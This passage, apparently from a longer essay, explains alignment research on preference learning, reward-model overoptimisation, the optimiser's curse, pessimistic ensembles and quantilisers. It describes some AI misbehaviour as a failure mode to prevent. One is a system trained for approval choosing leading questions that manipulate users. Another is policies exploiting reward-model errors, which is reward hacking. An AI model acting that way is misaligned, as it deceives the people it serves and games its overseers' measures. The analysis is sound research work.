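Double Thompson sampling did best. With about a tenth as many comparisons, it matched what the passive method achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that it uses comparisons on answers already known to be poor, which would be the mistake of asking about option C. Double Thompson sampling compares only answers that at least one reward model scores highest.

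One prompt illustrates the advantage of tracking uncertainty. The simulated raters preferred the first of two answers 57.5 per cent of the time, but during training both double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration sometimes predicted that they would prefer the second. Double Thompson sampling kept exploring because the ensemble's uncertainty range still included the correct preference, and it corrected its prediction, whereas Boltzmann exploration never did.

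The tenfold saving is impressive, but no humans took part. A larger language model trained on human comparisons simulated the raters and also judged the results. Its choices followed the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, which real people's choices may not. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that efficient exploration might bring superhuman creativity forward by decades, but an experiment with simulated raters is weak evidence for that.

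*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used comparisons that people had made. Their program chose them from a pool of about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Picking the pairs with the highest information gain was no better than picking at random, as Gleave and Irving had also found in 2022.

The problem came from choosing many questions at once. Suppose a reward model's predictions are uncertain for summaries of posts about divorce. All the pairs about divorce then get a high score, so the program puts many of them into the same batch, even though the first few answers would make the rest unnecessary. In the experiment, only about 70 per cent of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Melo and colleagues therefore added a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. With this bonus, the program needed 33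 per cent fewer labels than random choice to predict preferences equally well. On a separate set of news summaries, which differed from the training data, it needed 68 per cent fewer. With much larger language models, the reduction on the Reddit posts was still 31 to 33 per cent.

A one-third reduction in labels is much smaller than a tenfold one, but the two studies worked under different conditions. Dwaracherla and colleagues could compare any two of 100 freshly written answers, and they measured the quality of the system's top-ranked answer. Melo and colleagues had to choose from a fixed pool, and they measured how well the reward model predicted preferences across the whole range of answers, including ones that no sensible system would give. The smaller figure is probably the safer guide for companies that collect real comparisons. Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that the diversity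 bonus can favour nonsensical prompts, because these can look very different from everything else.

### Recognising an ambiguous case

All these methods are meant to speed up learning. Safety researchers would also like a system to detect the rare cases that its training data don't cover. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call this inductive ambiguity identification and illustrate it with a parable about a neural network that was supposed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. In the training photographs, the Soviet tanks all appeared on sunny days and the American tanks all appeared on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Ideally it would have detected that both explanations fitted its data and asked a person about an American tank in the sun.

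The guarantee they would like comes from a 2008 framework called "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains it as a game:

1. Someone picks a true rule from a known set of hypotheses and hides it from the learner.
2. In each round, the learner gets a new case and either answers or says "I don't know".
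3. If it answers and is off by more than a small margin, it loses the whole game.
4. If it says "I don't know", it gets to see the label for that case.

The learner has to avoid losing while saying "I don't know" only a limited number of times, so it keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and answers only if they all agree. If its two hypotheses about the tanks are "type" and "brightness", it asks about the first bright American tank and then drops "brightness". If the labels are always right, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with $N$ hypotheses asks at most $N-1$ questions.

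The limit is also low for some infinite sets. Suppose a person's utility for a basket of fruit is a fixed amount per apple plus a fixed amount per pear, and she can state it exactly. After asking about one apple and one pear, the learner can calculate the value of every basket. With $d$ kinds of fruit, it needs at most $d$ questions. Unlike conformal prediction, this method works even if later baskets don't resemble earlier ones. It also allows no errors, which matters because Taylor and colleagues want a guarantee for settings in which even one error could be unacceptable.

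### Why neural networks don't get this guarantee

A neural network can represent far more than a fixed value for each fruit. For almost any basket the learner hasn't asked about, some networks that fit all the earlier answers give it a high value and others give it a low one. A learner that answers only when they all agree will say "I don't know" almost every time, so it would be safe but useless.

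Developers could consider only the networks that training is likely to produce, or train ten networks and check whether they agree. The learner would then ask less often, but the proof would no longer apply, because networks that nobody trained might disagree. Trained networks can also agree on a mistake, as they did in the ensembles whose members all rewarded lists.

The proof also requires the true rule to be among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose the person likes apples but doesn't want fifty of them. The fruit learner asks about one apple, multiplies by fifty and confidently gives the wrong value. It never outputs "I don't know" because all its remaining hypotheses agree. This is misspecification again, and it is worse here than in most learning methods because the framework was meant to rule out confident mistakes.

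Taylor and colleagues mention a version of KWIK learning that works in some cases where the true rule is missing, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for simple linear rules. If that number doubled with each dimension, thirty dimensions would require about a billion labels.

MIRI's talk suggests a weaker assumption, a "grain of truth". If $P$ is the correct prior over rules and $Q$ is the system's own, it requires

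$$Q(f)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{k}\,P(f)\quad\text{for every rule } f.$$

With $k=100$, the system can give the truth as little as a hundredth of the probability it should have, but not zero. Early results suggested that a learner could then do fairly well in some settings while avoiding catastrophes. This would be an improvement on having to know the right prior.

### Clarifying questions from language models

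A language model can ask about almost anything, and users can reply in their own words. Suppose a user tells a travel agent built on a language model to book a flight to San José, and the agent is 80 per cent sure that she means the one in California, not Costa Rica. A correct booking has a utility of 10 for her, a wrong one has a utility of −200, and answering a question lowers her utility by 1. Guessing yields $0.8\times10-0.2\times200=-32$ on average, while asking yields 9.

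Training on comparisons can nevertheless teach the agent to guess. If the raters are like the users, four in five have California in mind. They will slightly prefer the agent that books the flight at once, while the others will strongly prefer the one that asks. Guessing therefore wins 80 per cent of the comparisons. As in the Pell Grant example, the comparisons don't record how strong each preference is, so the reward model wrongly scores guessing above asking.

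Training on whole conversations avoids this, since the agent learns how bad the consequences of a wrong guess are. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* penalizes extra turns, which in effect determines how much each question counts against the agent, and the developers have to choose the size of that penalty.

A written instruction to "ask when unsure" also leaves open how unsure an AI must be before it asks. An AI that is 80 per cent sure what the user wants should ask before booking a flight, but it can name a temporary file without asking, because the user can easily rename it. The instruction should take into account how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do, and whether anyone can undo it.

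Long tasks make this harder. An agent that makes 50 independent choices and is 95 per cent sure of each has only an 8 per cent chance of getting all of them right. If it asks about all 50, it might save the user little or no work. It would do better to ask early about the few choices on which many others depend, and to make the rest easy to change. Identifying those few choices is the kind of planning Boutilier had in mind, since a question can be valuable mainly for what it lets the agent ask or do next.

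Tests of whether an agent asks at the right times should include tasks with complete instructions, because an agent that always asks will look excellent if every task is ambiguous. A good test would also record unnecessary questions and whether the agent used the answers.

### The limits of asking

Boutilier's model gives every question a fixed cost and every kind of question a fixed error rate, but real people get tired. Suppose a system's first questions of the day get wrong answers 10 per cent of the time and are worth 2.38 each, as in the table above. If asking too many questions raises the error rate to 40 per cent, the later ones are worth nothing. Someone who has approved ninety harmless requests may also approve the ninety-first without reading it. A system that calculates the value of each question separately doesn't account for how that question makes later answers less reliable.

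Even fresh raters are unreliable. Melo and colleagues report that raters of language-model answers typically agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. Asking more people can help if their errors are independent, but a vote adds nothing if they all share the same misconception. With independent errors at a rate of 30 per cent, one person's answer to the A/B/C question is worth 0.74 and a majority vote of three is worth about 1.43, so three times the work yields about twice the value.

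The error rate also depends on the question. According to Chajewska and colleagues, people are most likely to make mistakes when a question is close to the point at which they are indifferent. On a scale from 0 to 1, their program's first question was on average 0.41 away from that point and its third only 0.13, so the questions tended to get harder as the program approached a decision.

Questions can also influence the answers. Chajewska and colleagues cite research showing that the utilities people state depend on the order in which the interviewer tries different odds. In medical advice, a careful interviewer can reduce this error. It is more worrying in a system that words its own questions and benefits from particular answers.

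Suppose the system can ask the A/B/C question neutrally or in a leading way, such as "You'd be happy with A, wouldn't you?" Asked neutrally, people say yes only if $u_1$ is right. Asked the leading question, three-quarters of the people with $u_2$ say yes as well. If the system takes every yes at face value, this is what happens on average:

| | Share who say yes | Utility the system expects | Utility people get |
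|---|---|---|---|
| No question | – | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Neutral question | 80% | 9 | 9 |
| Leading question | 95% | 9.75 | 5.25 |

The system chooses the leading question, although people would be better off if it had asked nothing. A consistent Bayesian could not make this mistake. Because it gives $u_1$ a probability of 80 per cent before asking, its probabilities after the answer must also average 80 per cent, so it can't expect 95 per cent of people to give answers that prove $u_1$ right. But this protects people only if the system correctly models how its wording affects them. A system rewarded in training for getting people's approval has no such constraint, and would learn to ask the leading question because more people say yes to it.

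## Acting on an estimated utility without exploiting its errors

Even after a system has asked every question worth asking, it still has to act on an estimate that contains mistakes. The natural rule of choosing the option with the highest estimated utility favours overrated options as well as good ones, since either can come out on top.

### The optimiser's curse

In *The Optimizer’s Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler imagine an analyst who estimates the value of three options that are all truly worth 0. Her errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each estimate is fair when taken by itself. But the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, and anyone who picks that option and believes the estimate will be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment grows with the number of options:

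| Number of options, all worth 0 | Average estimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

With $N$ options, the average stays below $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result to analyse how well a system can do by picking the best of several answers.

The curse lies in the valuation and not necessarily in the choice, as *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains. With three worthless options, the analyst could not have chosen better. When the options differ, she usually finds the best one but still expects too much of it. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) puts the disappointment at 0.54 when the true values of three options lie one unit apart, although she picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. (The original paper had put it at 0.22.)

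Over-optimism leads to bad choices when a system compares the option it rates highest with one whose value it knows well. Suppose a familiar option is certain to be worth 2, and the highest-rated of 1,000 new options has an estimated value of 3.24 but is actually worth 0. The system chooses the new option and gets 0 instead of 2.

### What a prior can correct

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to apply Bayes' rule before choosing. Suppose the true values follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$. An option with estimate $V$ then has an expected true value of

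$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m).$$

This pulls every estimate towards the mean, more strongly when the errors are large compared with the real differences. If all the options are worth 0, then $m$ and $\tau^2$ are both 0 and every estimate shrinks to 0. The corrected figure is right on average for any option with that estimate, including the highest one, so choosing the highest adds no bias.

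If all the errors have the same variance, the correction changes what the system expects but not what it chooses. When the errors differ in size, the choice can change too. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction to the problem, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and is almost exact. The other nine labels have large random errors and read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

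All nine of these boxes held 45 coins, including the one marked 60, which looks best. Someone who knew the size of the errors could have suspected this, because errors of that size would by themselves give the nine labels a variance of about 70, close to their actual variance of about 72. Hardly any of the spread reflects real differences between the boxes, so the estimate of 60 shrinks almost to the nine labels' average of 49, which makes the box marked 50 the better choice.

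A wrong prior leaves part of the bias in place. If 1,000 options are all worth 0 but the system assumes that their true values vary, it mistakes some of the noise for real quality:

| Assumed standard deviation of the true values | Corrected estimate of the best-looking option |
|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 2.59 |

Companies that run many online experiments face the same problem when they launch the versions that tested best. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after the winners are selected. Their method adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the best correction also depends on the decision-maker's objective, such as valuing the winner accurately or minimising regret.

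The most damaging mistake in using a learned utility function is probably misjudging where its errors are large. Suppose a system chooses among a million options whose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its estimates are fairly accurate for all but 1,000 options, which are so unlike its data that its estimates for them are almost worthless.

| | 999,000 ordinary options | 1,000 strange options |
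|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the errors | 1 | 10 |
| Highest estimate | 6.9 | 32.6 |
| Corrected as if all errors had standard deviation 1 | 3.4 | 16.3 |
| Correct expected value | 3.4 | 0.3 |

A system that assumes equal errors everywhere picks a strange option, expects a utility of 16.3 and gets 0.3. With errors like these, a wider search makes the outcome worse. If the system had searched only 1,000 options, one of them strange, it would have got about 1.6 on average, because it would usually have picked the best ordinary option.

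### Measuring overoptimisation

Trained language models show the same pattern, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true objective falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have been too expensive. They labelled comparisons with the gold model, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, optimised a policy against a small model, and scored the results with the gold model.

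In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original one. For best-of-$n$ it is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score followed these formulas:

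$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Both rise and then fall. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for searches of up to 60,000.

The simple optimiser's curse cannot explain the fall. If errors follow a bell curve and are independent of the true reward, a higher learned reward always means a higher true reward on average, though the increase is smaller than it appears. Gao and colleagues conclude that at least some of the errors must be of another kind. Larger reward models and more data helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

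These results come from models of the GPT-3 generation, but later work has found the same pattern even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons.

How far is it worth optimising with a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average improvement over the original policy can't exceed

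$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. The data contain no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than find the best of roughly $2pM$ relevant answers. This gives the same square root as in the optimiser's curse.

If $p=1$, the limit set by the data is $3.8\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by just over a third. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached rose almost exactly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. They advise letting the allowed divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number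 of comparisons. The theoretical model leaves out what a reward model can infer about new answers from similar ones, and the tests used neither human raters nor reinforcement learning.

### Why limiting the divergence may not be enough

Developers usually restrain optimisation by subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping the training early, although they suspected that the result depended on their settings. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, recall what the best policy looks like under such a penalty. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, its new probability is proportional to

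$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose all answers are worth 0 and the reward model scores them correctly, except for one in a million that it overrates by 20. Its average error is 0.00002, too small for any ordinary test to detect. But with $\beta=1$, each overrated answer becomes about 485 million times as likely relative to the others, and together they make up 99.8 per cent of the policy's output. If the model overrated them by 10 instead, they would make up only 2 per cent.

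Fluri and colleagues (2024) studied how a reward model with a low average error can still produce a bad policy. A low enough error would rule this out. If the average error is $e$ and an answer has original probability $p$, the model can't have misrated that answer by more than $e/p$. But a particular page of text might have a probability of $10^{-50}$, so no realistic test could bring $e$ low enough to make that limit useful.

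The penalty is weaker still if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues (2024) examined such errors. Suppose the model overrates one answer in $10^{12}$ by a million. A policy that gives such answers a total probability of one in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, gets an average learned reward of 1,000. The other 999 of every 1,000 answers are no better than before, and the policy's KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02. If the errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a divergence of 500,000.

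Developers can cap the learned reward at, say, 10, which removes the enormous errors but leaves moderate ones. With $\beta=0.5$, an error of 10 has the same effect as an error of 20 does with $\beta=1$.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

It would help if the system could detect which of its estimates are unreliable. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to do this for rewards that people write by hand. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward contains no penalty for it.

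The robot treats the reward she wrote, $\tilde w$, as evidence about the reward she wants, $w^*$. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\;\propto\;e^{\,\beta\,G(\tilde w,\,w^*)}.$$

$G$ is the average true reward that a robot would collect in those places by following $\tilde w$. One way to approximate the calculation is to simulate this robot, treat its behaviour as a human demonstration, and apply inverse reinforcement learning. The more skilled the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards, the more of these demonstrations it includes.

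Suppose a step on lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10, and the robot starts by giving the three values equal probability. The places Alice had in mind contained no lava, so what she wrote fits all three values equally well, and the robot is right to keep their probabilities equal. But the average value is 0, so a robot that maximises the average will take a short cut through lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst candidate, under which each step on lava is worth −10.

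In simulated maps, this robot stepped on lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. When the correlation between two sensors broke, so that lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other, the robot went to a target on which both agreed. In a harder version, each terrain produced 50 raw measurements and the robot had no label for lava. The method still worked if Alice's reward used the raw measurements, but it did worse if her reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

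The robot can't tell good surprises from bad ones, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Its choices also depend on what counts as zero, as in the Pell Grant example. If its starting position counts as zero under every candidate, the robot tends to stay there when it is very unsure. Using the average terrain of the training maps as zero worked best, perhaps because the test maps were similar to them.

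### Ways of being cautious

Planning for the worst candidate is one of several rules that a system can apply to a set of candidate utilities $u_1,\dots,u_K$, whether they come from a posterior or from an ensemble of reward models. The last rule in this table doesn't need a set, because it limits the search instead:

| Rule | How it scores or chooses | Benefit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar u=\frac1K\sum_i u_i$ | Best on average if the probabilities are right | A few badly mistaken candidates can put a bad option on top |
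| Worst case | $\min_i u_i$ | Safe if at least one candidate doesn't overrate the option | One gloomy candidate can rule out a good option |
| Uncertainty penalty | $\bar u-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$ | Avoids disputed options | Also penalises unusually high ratings |
| Lower-tail average | Mean of the lowest fraction $a$ of the $u_i$ | Gives bad cases extra weight without letting one decide | Needs many candidates, and someone must choose $a$ |
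| Quantilisation | Random draw from the top fraction $q$ of ordinary actions | Limits harm even if the utility is badly wrong | Needs a safe source of actions and misses exceptional ones |

Suppose ten reward models rate three answers. Eight give answer X a 10 and two give it a −5. Nine give answer Y a 7 and one gives it a 4. All ten give answer Z a 5.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
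| Mean | 7 | 6.7 | 5 | X |
| Average of the lowest half | 4 | 6.4 | 5 | Y |
| Mean minus 0.1 times the variance | 3.4 | 6.6 | 5 | Y |
| Worst case | −5 | 4 | 5 | Z |

The variance penalty can wrongly reject an answer because one model rates it highly. Suppose nine models rate answer W at 5 and one rates it at 25. W has the same mean and variance as X, so it also scores 3.4 and loses to Z, even though no model rates W below Z.

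Hahami and colleagues derive a formula without this flaw. They imagine an adversary who may replace the system's distribution over rewards with a worse one, but who pays for every departure from it. The resulting score is

$$-b\,\ln\!\Big(\frac1K\sum_i e^{-u_i/b}\Big),$$

where a smaller $b$ makes departures cheaper for the adversary. With $b=5$, the scores are 2.1 for X, 6.6 for Y, 5 for Z and 5.5 for W. As $b$ grows, the score approaches the mean, and as $b$ shrinks to zero, it approaches the worst case. If the ratings follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2b$. That shortcut can go badly wrong for other distributions. With $b=1$, it gives X a score of −11, although no model rated X below −5.

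They suggest setting $b$ equal to the strength of the KL penalty, which removes one arbitrary choice, though they admit that the two serve different purposes. They report no experiments. The variance is hard to estimate in practice, since an estimate from five reward models has a typical error of about 71 per cent. They also start from another standard way of deriving policies and get a mirror-image formula in which uncertainty raises the score, so the choice to be pessimistic needs a separate justification.

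A system with correct probabilities would not need pessimism. Choosing the action with the highest mean utility already maximises expected utility, and a correct prior removes the optimiser's curse. Pessimism makes sense as protection against errors that the probabilities don't account for, so nobody can calculate exactly how much of it to use.

### Pessimism with language models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules in a setting like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among raters.

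For best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 answers, they saw no overoptimisation with the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but they did see it with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores exceeded those of single reward models by about 30 per cent without label noise and by up to about 75 per cent with it. For reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, eliminating it required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

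Pessimism probably works less well than these results suggest. Random mislabelling doesn't favour any particular kind of answer, whereas real raters share habits such as preferring long answers. No rule can penalise an error that every model makes, as when all the models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles overrated lists.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation the approach needs or extended it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got similar gold scores from one reward model with three output heads as from three separate models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to training without a separate reward model. It derives an implied reward from each of several trained policies and takes the lowest.

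A penalty can also work without an ensemble. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal representation lies far from that of ordinary answers, and shows that this amounts to penalising uncertainty. Such a penalty discourages unusual answers even when every reward model would overrate them. But it relies on distance being a good predictor of error, which *Pessimism's Paradox* gave some reason to doubt.

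### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

All these rules still pick the option with the highest score, so a strong enough search may find an option that avoids the penalty. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilisers, illustrates the danger with a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what a competent person might do in its place. It ranks them by estimated utility and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$. In the exact definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), an action with ordinary probability $P(x)$ gets probability $P(x)/q$ if its expected utility lies above the cut-off, and 0 if it lies below. (Actions exactly at the cut-off share what is left.)

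No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. Suppose one ordinary action in a million is disastrous, and the estimated utility wrongly ranks all the disastrous ones at the top. With $q=0.01$, the quantiliser picks a disastrous action once in 10,000 decisions, while a maximiser picks one every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this with choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random good-enough apple is very probably fine, even if nobody knows which one is rotten.

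The table shows the trade-off, assuming that the utilities of ordinary actions follow a bell curve and the system estimates them correctly:

| Fraction $q$ | Average gain, in standard deviations | Harm grows at most by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 |

Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar property, because drawing $n$ answers makes a rare answer at most $n$ times as likely. With 100 answers per prompt, a one-in-a-million answer is selected at most once in 10,000 prompts on average, however much the reward model overrates it. The exponential formula for a KL penalty gives no such limit.

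The guarantee depends on how safe the actions in the trusted distribution are. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such a distribution would come from. If it imitates people who are occasionally reckless, recklessness may become up to $1/q$ times as common. The guarantee also weakens over long tasks. If an agent quantilises each of five steps separately with $q=0.01$, a harmful sequence of five steps can become ten billion times as likely. The agent could quantilise over whole plans instead, but then it would need a trusted distribution of whole plans.

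It is also unclear how to set $q$. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open whether an agent could adapt its own threshold as it learned about its environment. A quantiliser is also nearly useless for finding something that ordinary behaviour almost never produces, such as a proof that no mathematician has found. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects a significant loss of performance because the restriction applies to everything the agent plans, and doubts that the method will be worth it. That seems right for a general-purpose agent, but it is less convincing for routine work that people already do well, where avoiding a rare disaster matters more than the last bit of performance.

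### When every option looks dangerous

Worst-case rules become stricter as designers add candidates. Suppose each candidate utility has a 5 per cent chance of rating a useful action below doing nothing, independently of the others. The action passes a worst-case test 60 per cent of the time with ten candidates, but only 0.6 per cent of the time with 100. Real candidates tend to agree more than this, so the effect is usually weaker. Still, a wider set of hypotheses is the main protection against misspecification, and under a worst-case rule it also makes the system reject more useful actions. If the set includes the anti-rational interpretation of a person, every action that helps her under one candidate hurts her under another, and the system will never do anything.

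Doing nothing is sometimes terrible too. Suppose a surgical robot is halfway through an operation and has ten candidate utilities, which it considers equally likely. Continuing is worth 10 under nine of them and −100 under the tenth. Stopping now is worth −90 under all ten.

| Rule | Continue | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | −90 | Continue |
| Average of the lowest fifth | −45 | −90 | Continue |
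| Worst case | −100 | −90 | Stop |

The worst-case rule favors a certain disaster over a one-in-ten chance of a slightly bigger one. It would do so even if the chance were one in a billion, because it ignores probabilities. A lower-tail average weights each of the worst candidates by at most $1/a$ times its probability, so very improbable ones get little weight.

Caution can also lose more value than it saves, even when it works as intended. If a rule lowers the value of every decision by 1 and prevents one disaster in 10,000 decisions, it is worth using only if the disaster would lose more than 10,000. The rule is probably not worth using for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but it might be for an agent that controls a power station.

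Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the key to using their posterior well will be asking the designer follow-up questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with risk-averse planning. A robot that stops at the edge of unfamiliar ground and asks Alice about it can avoid the lava and still collect the gold. The surgical robot may have no time to ask, so its designers have to decide in advance how much weight it should give to its worst hypothesis.
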